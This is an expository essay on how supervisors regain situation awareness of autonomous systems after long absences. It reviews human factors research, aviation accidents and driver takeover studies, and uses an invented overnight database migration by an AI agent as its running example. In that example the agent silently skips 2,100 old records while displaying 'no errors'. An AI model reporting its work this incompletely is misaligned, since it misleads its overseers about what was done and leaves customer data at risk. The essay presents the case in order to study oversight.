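# Situation awareness of supervisors who return to an autonomous system after a long absence

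## Supervision, situation awareness and the problem of returning

People who supervise autonomous systems often check on them only occasionally. A drone, a process plant or an AI agent (a system built on an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task through many steps, without approval of each step) works alone for minutes or hours before a supervisor returns and decides what happens next. To decide well, the supervisor has to work out what the system did and what state things are in now. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, has examined parts of this problem for more than forty years, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and cars.

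An invented but ordinary case shows the difficulty. At 8 p.m., an engineer assigns an AI agent to move her company's customer records from an old database to a new one, then goes home. When she opens her laptop at 7:50 the next morning, the screen shows "64 percent complete, no errors." Staff start entering orders at 8:00, so she has ten minutes to decide whether the agent should continue as it is, continue with corrections, or stop.

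The system has acted unwatched for almost twelve hours since the supervisor last looked at it. This time between two looks is the unobserved interval. A check-in is a short, usually scheduled look in which the supervisor may continue, correct or stop the system. Hers will last ten minutes, which gives her about one minute for every seventy-one minutes of the system's work.

Her arrangement with the agent is a form of supervisory control, in which a machine does the work and a person sets goals, watches or checks, and steps in when needed. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society in London, Mica Endsley divides any controlled task into four jobs: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Supervisory control is the ninth of ten levels on Endsley's scale of automation. At that level, the computer does the last three jobs alone and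 shares the monitoring with a human. At the tenth level, full automation, the human has no part. On this scale, the overnight job runs at level ten while the engineer sleeps and drops to level nine for ten minutes in the morning.

### Perception, comprehension, projection

When the engineer sits down, she lacks what is usually called situation awareness. Endsley's 1988 definition, which most of the field still uses, has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what comes next.

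In the database case, perception covers facts such as the 64 percent figure, that the agent is still running and, if she finds it, the list of 2,100 records that the agent skipped. Comprehension begins when she sees that the skipped records all have dates in an old format. They are the company's oldest accounts, and "no errors" means only that the agent did not count skipping as an error. Projection is foreseeing that the agent will finish copying in the early afternoon and then, as instructed, delete the old database, including the skipped accounts. A supervisor who reads every number on the screen correctly could still approve the run if she does not get beyond perception.

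On December 20, 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia. In Endsley's account, the crew had typed "R" into the flight computer for a beacon named Rozo, but the computer's database used R for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. The pilots took more than a minute to notice, then spent several minutes trying to work out what the automation was doing. Endsley classes this as a loss of situation awareness at the second level, understanding. The pilots turned back toward the right course and kept descending. They knew their altitude, but nothing indicates that they knew how close the ground was.

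The crew were highly experienced and in their seats, and they had been out of the loop for little more than a minute. A person is out of the loop when they are responsible for a system but are not following or controlling what it does. The engineer has been out of the loop all night, though she faces less immediate danger.

### Measuring what a person knows

Researchers mostly test situation awareness by asking questions with right answers. In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze a simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask the person, for example, which aircraft is closest, which pump is losing pressure or what will happen in the next few minutes. They then compare the answers with what was true in the simulator at that moment.

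The method only works if the task can be frozen, which Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, gave as a limit on its use in real work. They tried recordings of brain activity instead, using one dataset of 24 people and another of 29. A less drastic alternative is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which asks people questions while the task runs and the displays stay visible. SPAM measures response time as well as accuracy, since a quick reply suggests that the person either knew the answer or knew where to look. Knowing where to look may be most of what we can expect from a supervisor who has just returned.

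The easiest method is to have people rate their own awareness on a scale afterward, but it is also the least trustworthy. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews that together covered at least 477 studies, found 38 measuring tools, most with little evidence behind them, and recommended SAGAT as the best current practice. Most of the studies that compared the most popular self-rating scale with direct questioning found no significant correlation between the two. Self-ratings seem to follow confidence and workload, and people whose task turned out well may rate their awareness highly even when they knew little.

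During a check-in, the engineer will decide at two minutes to eight whether to keep looking, based on whether she feels she understands the situation. That feeling is a self-rating, and nobody freezes the screen to test her.

Charles Billings discussed the standard for judging situation awareness in the commentary that opens Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, the proceedings of a 1995 conference. He used a distinction he credited to Richard Pew between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness would match the real situation perfectly. Attainable awareness is what a perfect observer could assemble from the information available, and actual awareness is what a fallible person has. Billings argued that when actual awareness falls short of attainable, the fault lies in how the system presents information or in how people learn to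 use it. When attainable awareness falls short of ideal, either the information never reached the operator in a usable form or nobody understands the system well enough to supply it.

If the list of skipped records is on a second page that the engineer does not open, better design or training could fix the problem. But if the agent kept no such list, reading its activity record (the stored trace of its messages, actions, tool results and files) more carefully will not give her information that the record does not contain.

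Most measurements of situation awareness have been made in simulators, and a SAGAT score normally describes someone who was doing the task when the simulation paused. The technique would also work for a supervisor returning after twelve hours away, since someone could pause the agent, close the laptop and ask her about the situation. But the existing scores are a poor guide to how she would answer.

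### Three kinds of return

"Return" covers at least three situations that experiments study separately, and results from one do not transfer easily to another. The situations differ in how long the person was away, in the time budget (the time available before the automation reaches its limit or harm occurs), and in whether the person must act or only judge. The durations below are typical, and real cases do not always fit a single category.

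| Return | Typical absence | Typical time budget | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent takeover | Seconds to an hour, usually in the seat | Seconds | Take control and act |
| Resuming an interrupted task | Seconds to an hour | Set by the task | Pick up earlier work and act on it |
| Scheduled check-in | Hours, sometimes days | Minutes | Judge whether to continue, correct or stop |

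An urgent takeover begins with a takeover request, a signal from an automated vehicle that the person must resume control. Studies of drivers usually report the takeover time, which runs from that request or a critical event to the first steering, braking or button input and typically lasts seconds. An air traffic controller who turns from the radar screen to answer a call and then turns back is resuming an interrupted task. Studies of interrupted tasks usually measure the resumption lag, the delay between returning to a task and acting on it effectively again. The controller still remembers some of the plan they had before the call.

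The engineer has no half-finished plan of her own to recall, because the agent chose the steps. Unlike a driver who receives a takeover request, she has not been alerted to a problem, so she has to find out whether anything is wrong at all. A screen with no alerts is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short and still influential paper on process plants, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automatic control can hide a failure, because the controller keeps compensating for the drift and no trend shows until the process is beyond control.

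Bainbridge also reported that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. This gives some indication of how long a return takes. On Bainbridge's account, operators keep in mind less a set of readings than the results of their earlier predictions and decisions about the process, which take time to build up. Someone who must act at once therefore acts on minimum information. Bainbridge accepted manual shutdown where a plant could safely run on for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening, but held that failures developing within a few seconds required a reliable automatic response.

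The engineer's ten minutes is less time than those operators allowed themselves. They were preparing to control the plant, while she only has to judge the agent's work. Judging requires less precision than acting, but it requires knowing a much longer stretch of history. A driver who takes over can usually ignore what the car did ten miles back, but the engineer has to know what the agent did at three in the morning, because a mistake made then may still be in the new database. Whether she needs less time than someone preparing to take control is an empirical question, and fast takeover times do not answer it.

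### Bainbridge's irony

Bainbridge's paper is best known for the observation that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may be. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to do the rest and to monitor the machine. The operator's manual skill fades from disuse, and the operator does not build up detailed knowledge of the system's current state. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, restate the general pattern as a solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to solve.

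Part of Bainbridge's argument applies especially well to the check-in. A computer can decide faster than a person and weigh more factors, so no person can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The monitor can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions are acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the job, Bainbridge thought this left the monitor with an impossible task. That may be too strong for the database, where the engineer can compare a sample of fifty records with the originals, but this is less clear for work that has no original to compare with.

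Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the irony to AI agents and argue that overseeing them wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Much of their position paper is about people who sit with an agent, approve one request after another and gradually stop reading them. The engineer slept through the run, so fatigue is not her problem this morning, but the worry about fading skill also applies to her if agents do all the migrations from now on.

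### Does situation awareness explain anything?

Some researchers think the concept of situation awareness is misleading. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted it as a description of a phenomenon but warned against treating it as a cause, because the reasoning easily becomes circular. An investigator may conclude that a pilot missed a threat because the pilot had lost situation awareness, when the evidence for the loss is that the pilot missed the threat. At the 1995 conference, Flach compared the concept with caloric, a substance that physicists once thought flowed between hot and cold bodies. Caloric did not exist, but the measurements of heat were sound and remained useful.

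In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) broadened the criticism. Their main example was complacency, the supposed slackness of people who trust automation too much. They argued that such folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, cannot be shown false, and are applied to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted the field to study characteristics of performance and rely less on inferred states of mind.

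The dispute can affect who is blamed for accidents. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) described a criminal case in which prosecutors said that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people. Dekker argues that the phrase describes only the gap between what the operator knew then and what the investigator knows now, and that hindsight can always produce such a gap. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker, argues that only systems, not people, can lose situation awareness. On that view, the awareness is spread across the engineer, her laptop and the agent's record, so blaming her alone misreads the idea.

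Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended the concept more directly. They argued that researchers can measure situation awareness through behavior, physiology and self-report, and separately from performance, so claims about it can be falsified. The freeze method, for example, scores what a person knows at a given moment, before anyone learns how the task ends. Someone can score well and still fail, or know very little and succeed by luck. This seems a good answer to the charge of circularity when someone has actually measured situation awareness, but not when an accident report infers its loss from the crash.

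An earlier synthesis by Endsley put the correlation between situation awareness and performance at about 0.46. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, showed that this figure excluded roughly half of the results because they did not reach at least marginal statistical significance. When all 241 reported effects from 38 of the same papers were included, the correlation fell to 0.29, so awareness accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in performance rather than 21 percent. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also finds a moderate positive association.

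The defenders are right that the measure predicts performance, but only loosely, since people who know more about the situation do somewhat better on average. The correlation also does not show that the knowledge caused the better result, so much of Flach's warning still holds. The term is best used to describe what a supervisor knows, fact by fact, and not to explain why things went wrong. If the old accounts disappear that afternoon, the company cannot act on the explanation that she "lost situation awareness", but it can act on the finding that she did not know about 2,100 skipped records because the list was on a page she had no reason to open.

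## What a supervisor loses while the system runs alone

The engineer who left her agent running overnight began to forget what she meant to do next within seconds of closing the laptop. If she had stayed to watch the screen, her attention would have slipped within about half an hour. Supervisors come to trust an agent more over weeks of runs that seem to end well, and over months they lose the skill to do a migration by hand.

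In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley name four consequences of being out of the loop: operators miss changes that call for action, trust the computer too much, lose awareness of the system's state, and lose the skill to control it themselves. Most measurements of these losses come from people who stayed at their workstations, so it is unclear how far each loss applies to someone who was away.

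### Attention to a quiet screen

Bainbridge drew on vigilance research showing that even well-motivated people can usefully watch a display where little happens for only about half an hour. The supervisor's job makes this worse because, as Kaber and Endsley describe it, automation leaves the operator with less to do and more to watch, scanning many indicators for a rare event. They also cite evidence that people detect changes faster and more reliably when controlling a process than when only monitoring it.

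Leaving the supervisor one decision may be enough to help. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared degrees of automation in a simulated weapon-release task. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the participant, in the pilot's role, decided whether to fire. Participants responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. But in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on partly automated driving as mixed, and some studies found a marked rise in glances away from the road.

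Fading vigilance is less of a problem for a supervisor who checks in briefly than for one who watches for hours. During a ten-minute check-in, the engineer may pay closer attention than a colleague who has watched the progress bar since midnight. But she was away when the agent began to skip records at 3 a.m., so she could not have noticed it then, whereas the colleague might have.

### Memory for goals

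People who leave a task halfway have to remember what they were doing. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, proposed that they do this with ordinary memory and have no special store for unfinished business. A goal, in their model, is a mental representation of an intention to do something. Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active one at a given moment is the one that comes to mind and directs what the person does. The formula for activation is short:

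*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*)

Here *m* is the goal's activation, *n* is the number of times the person has thought of the goal since forming it, *T* is the time since they formed it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Activation rises each time the person thinks of the goal and falls as time passes.

If the person never thinks of the goal while away, *n* stays fixed and activation falls by half the natural logarithm of the ratio between the goal's later and earlier ages. Suppose a goal is one second old when the person turns to something else. Its activation will have fallen by ½ ln 60, or about 2.05, when the goal is one minute old, and by ½ ln 36,000, or about 5.25, when it is ten hours old. Ten hours is 600 times as long as a minute, but the predicted loss is only about two and a half times as large because activation falls fastest at first.

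The ten-hour figure extrapolates far beyond the data that Altmann and Trafton used to fit the model. Those data came from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, where people typically had to remember a goal for five to ten seconds. The short formula also assumes that the person keeps thinking of the goal at regular intervals. If the person thought of it only at the start, as they would before a night's sleep, the longer equation behind the formula adds about 0.7 to both figures.

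Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, tested the model with longer gaps. Students programmed a simulated video recorder, and a second task, chasing an airplane symbol with the mouse, interrupted them for 3 to 58 seconds. The resumption lag rose quickly at first and began to level off at around 15 to 25 seconds. A logarithmic curve fitted the averages almost perfectly, with the lag equal to 1,032 milliseconds plus 189.4 times the natural logarithm of the interruption in seconds. Monk and colleagues declined to draw conclusions beyond one minute, because extending the curve that far gives implausible results. The lag would be about 1.8 seconds after one minute and still only about 3.0 seconds after ten hours.

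The lag in that experiment was the time a student took to make the next click on a recorder that was exactly as the student had left it, with the cursor in its old place. The curve describes how long it takes to recover one small intention when nothing has changed, so three seconds is not a credible estimate of how long the engineer needs to pick up where she left off.

Cues are the part of the model that matters more for long absences. Newer goals displace an old one, and Altmann and Trafton argue that a person can then recall it only with the help of a cue they associate with it, either in the surroundings or in their own thoughts. The person must have had the cue and the goal in mind together before leaving. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* applies the same idea to intentions that people form now and carry out later, when something they perceive brings the intention to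 mind. If the engineer thought at 8 p.m. "I must check the old date formats" while looking at a record with such a date, seeing a similar record in the morning may bring the thought back, but a screen that shows "64 percent complete" probably will not.

Other experiments support the early part of the decline. Hodgetts and Jones found that people took longer to retrieve an interrupted goal when it had been suspended for longer and when the interruption was more complex. Altmann and Trafton (2015), in *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance*, noted that interruptions of only 2.7 seconds were enough to make people lose their place in a fixed sequence of steps. When asked how they kept their place, most participants described some form of rehearsal, repeating the step to themselves until they could resume, which works during half a minute of typing but not overnight.

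### Watching instead of deciding

Endsley and Kiris (1995) found that a person who stays present, remains alert and sees everything can still take over poorly, contrary to what memory decay and wandering attention would predict. Most discussions of the out-of-the-loop problem still start from their experiment.

In one experiment, students did a car-navigation task under five conditions that differed in how much they left to an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. In the first condition, the students worked without it. In the second, it recommended a choice. In the third, it acted if the student agreed, and in the fourth, it acted unless the student objected. In the fifth, it decided and acted alone. Then the expert system failed, and the students had to make the decisions themselves.

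Students who had worked with full automation were slower to decide after the failure than those who had made every decision themselves, and they scored lower on situation awareness. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. The awareness scores showed that students under automation could still report the basic facts of the situation but understood less of what those facts meant for the task.

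This is why Endsley and Kiris blamed passive processing. If the students had stopped paying attention, they should have missed the facts as well. Their workload ratings also didn't change with the degree of automation, so overload or idleness is an unlikely cause. That left the change of role, from working out a decision to looking at one already made. Endsley and Kiris called this the most likely explanation, which seems about right for a conclusion reached by elimination. It also fits the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember what they produced themselves better than what they only read.

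Kaber and Endsley followed this up by testing all ten levels of Endsley's scale. Thirty students had to eliminate colored boxes before the boxes reached the center of a screen, and the automation dropped out for a minute three times per trial. While the automation was working, students eliminated the most boxes at the levels where they chose the strategy and the computer only helped carry out actions. They eliminated fewer when they shared the choice of strategy with the computer, possibly because weighing its suggestions was extra work.

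The students under full automation watched every decision as it was made, for a few minutes, and still understood less than those who had decided for themselves. The engineer saw none of the agent's decisions during the migration, so there is little reason to expect that reading a list of them in the morning will give her the understanding that making them would have. Her one advantage over the students is that she knows she was away, whereas someone who has watched the screen all along can easily mistake having seen the facts for having understood them.

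### Trust that outruns the evidence

People who have found a system reliable may grow complacent about checking it. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Researchers commonly distinguish errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because no alarm sounded, from errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. A supervisor who approves the system's work at a check-in can make both errors at once, by accepting a bad suggestion and missing a problem that raised no alarm.

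Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed on takeoff at Detroit in 1987, killing everyone aboard but one. The crew had not set the flaps and slats for takeoff. The warning system that should have alerted them also failed, and they took its silence to mean that all was well. The engineer could make the same inference from seeing "No errors" on the screen.

Dekker and Hollnagel object that complacency is a label rather than an explanation, and their objection applies here too. We can avoid most of this difficulty by asking what the supervisor checked, and whether the system's record justified checking no more than that. An agent that fails on one night in twenty has a 60 percent chance of getting through ten nights in a row without a failure. After two good weeks the engineer may feel that she knows the agent well, but she cannot tell from those nights whether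 it is excellent or mediocre. Her evidence is even weaker if she judged those nights by the same progress screen, because an earlier run that skipped records would have looked like a success.

People use more specific shortcuts with AI agents. Research reviewed by Mitchell and colleagues found that experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to describe what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found that people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as signs of accuracy. These shortcuts are hard to give up because they save time and are often right, and a supervisor with ten minutes will need some of them. They are risky because the agent's own plan and tests are the quickest things to read at a check-in, and neither is independent of the agent's mistakes.

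No experiment described here tracks trust over months of daily check-ins. In the laboratory, failures usually occur within an hour, and participants first used the system that morning. Complacency could well be worse in a supervisor who has seen a year of good runs than these experiments suggest, but that is a guess based on the direction of the effect.

### Skill that fades over months

The fading of skill that Bainbridge described is the slowest loss and builds up over many absences. Kaber and Endsley were mainly concerned with manual control, the ability to take over a process and steer it back to safety. A pilot whose autopilot fails needs that ability within seconds, but the engineer could stop the agent and spend the day reading the manual.

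The supervisor needs the judgment to see that something is wrong, and she cannot look that up in ten minutes. She has to know what normal customer records look like, suspect that an old date format might cause problems in an import, and be able to write a quick query that counts the records in the source and the destination. People learn this largely by doing the work and making mistakes. Oversight depends on this judgment, and a test of whether someone can still do the whole job unaided would measure it only indirectly.

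Not all of the growing evidence on AI tools bears on this skill. Mitchell and colleagues gather reports of weaker analytical thinking, reduced vigilance and less ability to spot the patterns that indicate an abnormality. The last two affect abilities close to those the engineer needs. They also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity in the brain, but that is far from showing that they would miss an error in somebody else's work. Some developers reportedly feel so distant from the code an agent wrote that they struggle to find and fix even simple faults. These accounts are more relevant because they concern oversight, though the difficulty may reflect unfamiliarity with this particular code more than any lasting loss of skill. More time with the record helps a reviewer who doesn't know the code, but does little for one who no longer recognizes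 a fault on seeing it.

Newcomers are a greater concern. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who learn a task with AI assistance may never build the knowledge they would need to supervise it. The engineer has done migrations by hand and can lose that skill only slowly, but her successor may never have learned it. Experts are also at risk, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer lets an agent write in a language they barely know.

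### The lumberjack dispute

Human factors researchers use the term "lumberjack effect" for the claim that more automation improves performance when everything works but worsens it when the automation fails. The name refers to the idea that taller trees fall harder. If the claim is right, a supervisor who leaves an agent running all night can be expected to handle a failure the next morning worse than if the agent had done less on its own.

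The main statistical support is a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then computed Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1, and averaged it across experiments.

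| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The effects run in the direction the lumberjack claim predicts, but the individual experiments disagree a good deal. Of the eleven that measured situation awareness, five found a loss with more automation, four found no effect and two found a gain. One of the two gains came from the ten-level comparison with the colored boxes, which *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports at greater length. It is one of the clearest exceptions to the out-of-the-loop problem, although it came from the research program that produced the most quoted evidence for that problem. In that experiment, the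 correlation between automation and awareness was 0.60, and recovery after a failure was practically unrelated to the degree of automation.

Onnasch and colleagues thought the most important boundary was between automation that analyzes information and automation that chooses the action. Across that boundary, the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown reached −0.90. This result is the most relevant to AI agents, which choose nearly all of their actions. However, of the six experiments that crossed the boundary, only two seem to have measured recovery after a breakdown, and those two alone average about −0.9. The idea that deciding keeps people informed is plausible and agrees with Endsley and Kiris, but the −0.90 figure is weak evidence for it.

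*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* had described the earlier results as somewhat mixed. Jamieson and Skraaning posed a stronger challenge when they looked for the effect in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. Eight crews of three experienced operators worked through procedures with four levels of automation while a valve failed to close, and the crews with more automation did not cope worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that laboratory findings may not carry over to work of this kind. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from their parts. They would therefore rather build up design principles from studies of realistic settings than derive predictions from simple laboratory tasks.

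Endsley's reply criticized the experiment. Eight crews are very few for detecting a difference between four conditions. Every scenario contained a valve fault, so after the first one the crews were presumably expecting trouble. They had no competing tasks, and the display may have been good at showing what the automation was doing. The measure of situation awareness had not been validated and was taken at the end of each scenario, when the operators could already have worked out what had happened. Endsley added that the lumberjack effect is a claim about probabilities, which a few contrary studies do not refute, and cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. In 58 percent of them, people were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness.

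Endsley has the stronger argument about the experiment, because a null result from a study this small is weak evidence that there is no effect. The rest of the reply is weaker. Endsley counts nonsignificant trends in other small studies (p-values of 0.14 and 0.16) as support, which is generous if the complaint is about small samples. A list of accidents also cannot show that more automation makes failures worse, because it omits the failures that crews caught. Neither side has settled Jamieson and Skraaning's broader question of whether experienced people in realistic work suffer as students do in a laboratory.

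People who have handed decisions over to automation probably tend to recover somewhat worse when it fails, though good displays and experience may shrink the effect, perhaps to nothing. But in all of these experiments, a person is at the controls when the failure happens. When the engineer returns, the failure may be five hours old, and the agent may have based later work on it.

### What changes after hours or days

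Much of this research measures how well people retain what they once knew. The students with the video recorder knew which button came next, and the crews in the control room had followed the plant up to the moment the valve stuck. The engineer, however, never knew that the agent had met an unreadable date at 3 a.m. and skipped the record. In the memory model, *n* is zero for everything the agent did after she left, and the formula is undefined when *n* is zero. She has no memory of those events that could decay or be revived by a cue, so she can only learn about them from whatever the agent recorded.

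The phrase "getting back into the loop" can therefore be misleading. A controller who turns back to the radar after a phone call is recovering a picture that was accurate half a minute ago, while the engineer has to build one. How much effort that takes depends on how much happened and how well the record presents it, so the length of the absence is only a rough guide. She could have far more to learn after twenty minutes of a busy agent's work than after twelve hours in which the agent was waiting for a password.

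The engineer's memory of the system dates from 8 p.m. and may mislead her. If the company's web shop kept writing orders to the old database overnight, a customer whose record the agent copied at nine could have changed their address at ten. The copy would match what the engineer remembers and still be wrong. Her instruction to "delete the old database when you finish" may also be out of date, because it was sensible only as long as nothing new was going into that database. A driver whose attention drifts for half a minute also finds that the traffic has moved, but the destination is the same and the road is still in view. Overnight, the facts that justified a plan can change without any sign on the screen that shows the plan's progress.

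Memory can even make matters worse. People are poor at noticing changes they did not see happen, and someone who clearly remembers yesterday's situation may not think to ask whether it still holds. A colleague new to the project would have to ask which systems still write to the old database.

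## How quickly drivers take back control

Researchers have timed drivers taking back control hundreds of times, mostly in conditionally automated cars, which are Level 3 on the industry's scale from 0 to 5. On certain roads, such a car does all of the driving, and the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car signals. At Level 2, partial automation, the car also steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

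The driver can return more easily than the engineer because the driver gets an alarm, can see the road and has usually been away for only minutes. Takeover times are therefore probably close to a best case for how fast someone can come back and act.

### From the alarm to stable driving

A takeover begins with a signal, usually a tone and a dashboard symbol, sometimes with a vibration or a tug on the seat belt. Drivers then have to notice the signal, make sense of it, choose a response, move their hands and feet to the controls, and steer or brake (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*). These stages overlap, since drivers can reach for the wheel while still deciding how to respond.

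Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed the stages of a takeover in a simulator with 60 people aged 20 to 76. Some of them were playing Tetris on a tablet at 120 km/h when they were asked to take over. After highly distracting drives, 90 percent of drivers had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7 seconds, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8. Because these times cover 90 percent of drivers, they are well above the averages that most researchers report.

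The physical part of a takeover is quick. In a test-track study, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, found that most drivers had looked up from a game and put their hands on the wheel within about two seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite two studies in which the time to get physically ready hardly changed across situations, perhaps because it is mostly reflex.

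Drivers take longer to decide to take back control after a long period of automated driving. Portron, Perrotte and colleagues (2024), in *Getting back in the loop*, split takeover time at the driver's first look at the road. After five minutes of automated driving, drivers took 0.9 seconds on average to look up and another 2.2 seconds to switch the automation off. After an hour, they took about 1.3 and 3.3 seconds.

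Researchers disagree about when to stop timing a takeover. Some stop when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for a deliberate input, which they commonly define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. If a driver grabs the wheel at once but thinks for two seconds before steering or braking, the second method gives a takeover time about two seconds longer than the first.

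Neither definition covers the driving that follows. In Portron and colleagues' experiment, drivers who avoided the car ahead changed lanes an average of about ten seconds after switching off the automation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an earlier study in which some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing else to prevent a collision.

Drivers do better when there is no hazard to avoid. Pipkorn and colleagues mention a study on public roads in which everyone was driving steadily within five seconds. *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, a study of twenty drivers in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco, found almost no after-effects of automation on manual driving.

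### The 2019 baseline

Researchers most often quote an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, from the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. It covered 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 mean takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. One of the shortest, 0.87 seconds, came from an experiment in which drivers only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign. Only five of the studies used a real car.

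To find out what makes takeovers faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments.

| Difference between the conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
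| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, anticipation and sound are each based on five or fewer studies. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but age had no consistent effect on how quickly drivers took over, possibly because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

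Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 means. It predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects multiply. The model predicts 2.15 seconds for the baseline case, an urgent situation with an audible request and a driver who is looking at something but holding nothing. Holding a device multiplies the baseline by *e*^0.231, or 1.26, giving 2.71 seconds. Low urgency multiplies the baseline by *e*^0.466, or 1.59, giving 3.43 seconds. A driver holding a phone in a low-urgency situation would take about 4.3 seconds.

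The average of 2.72 seconds probably underestimates how long real drivers take. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and practice alone shortens takeover time by about a second. The reported means also exclude participants who did not respond at all. A driver facing a first takeover request is likely to be slower than this average.

### Fast because it was urgent

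The largest increase in takeover time in the table came from giving drivers more time. Extra time does little to reduce people's ability to react, so Zhang and colleagues explain the increase using a distinction from braking research between the ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. Drivers with more time check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over.

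In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed 25 studies that showed drivers taking longer to resume control when they had more time to do so. For time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, the average takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, or roughly two-fifths to half of the available time.

A driver who takes over in one second may therefore have been ready, or may have been reacting to a stationary truck just ahead. In several experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers reacted quickly but dangerously, braking or steering hard, when time was short or their mental workload was high. A manufacturer could even shorten its takeover times by warning drivers later, which would make the car less safe.

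The average also gives little information about the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time in a condition and its standard deviation, so takeover times tend to vary more in conditions where drivers are slower on average. Allowing drivers the mean plus two standard deviations would give them about 1.4 seconds in the stop-sign experiment, where the standard deviation was 0.24 seconds, and about 38 seconds in the experiment with the countdown, where it was 9.3 seconds.

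Designers who add a fixed margin to the average takeover time will therefore leave too little time in conditions where people are slow to respond. Even two standard deviations may be too few, because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their data to set safe time budgets, since a single extreme case, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, may lead to an accident.

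### When nobody is in a hurry

Eriksson and Stanton also measured takeovers without time pressure, such as those before a planned highway exit. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at 70 mph and either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it prompted them to resume control. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

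The slowest of these takeovers lasted more than nine times as long as the average in the meta-analysis. But the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so the driver is unlikely to have been out of the loop for even a minute. The driver may simply have been finishing a paragraph before responding. A long takeover time is therefore poor evidence of a long or deep absence, just as a short one is poor evidence of readiness.

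The Southampton researchers concluded that if manufacturers gave drivers the same lead time in routine handovers as in studies of emergencies, such as seven seconds, they would stress drivers for no reason, and some drivers would swerve or brake harshly.

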